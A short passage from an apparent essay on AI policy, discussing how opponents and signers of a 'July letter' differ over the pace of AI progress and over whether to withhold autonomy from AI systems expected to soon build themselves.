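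Some of the disagreement is about speed. Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most opponents of the July letter want progress that is fast by historical standards, while its signers want at least that much and fear something far faster. People who disagree about whether AI will soon build itself can therefore support the same rate of progress, but they would still disagree about withholding autonomy. Those who doubt that AI will soon build itself would see only lost products, while those who expect it would see a delay of a few months as time they urgently need.
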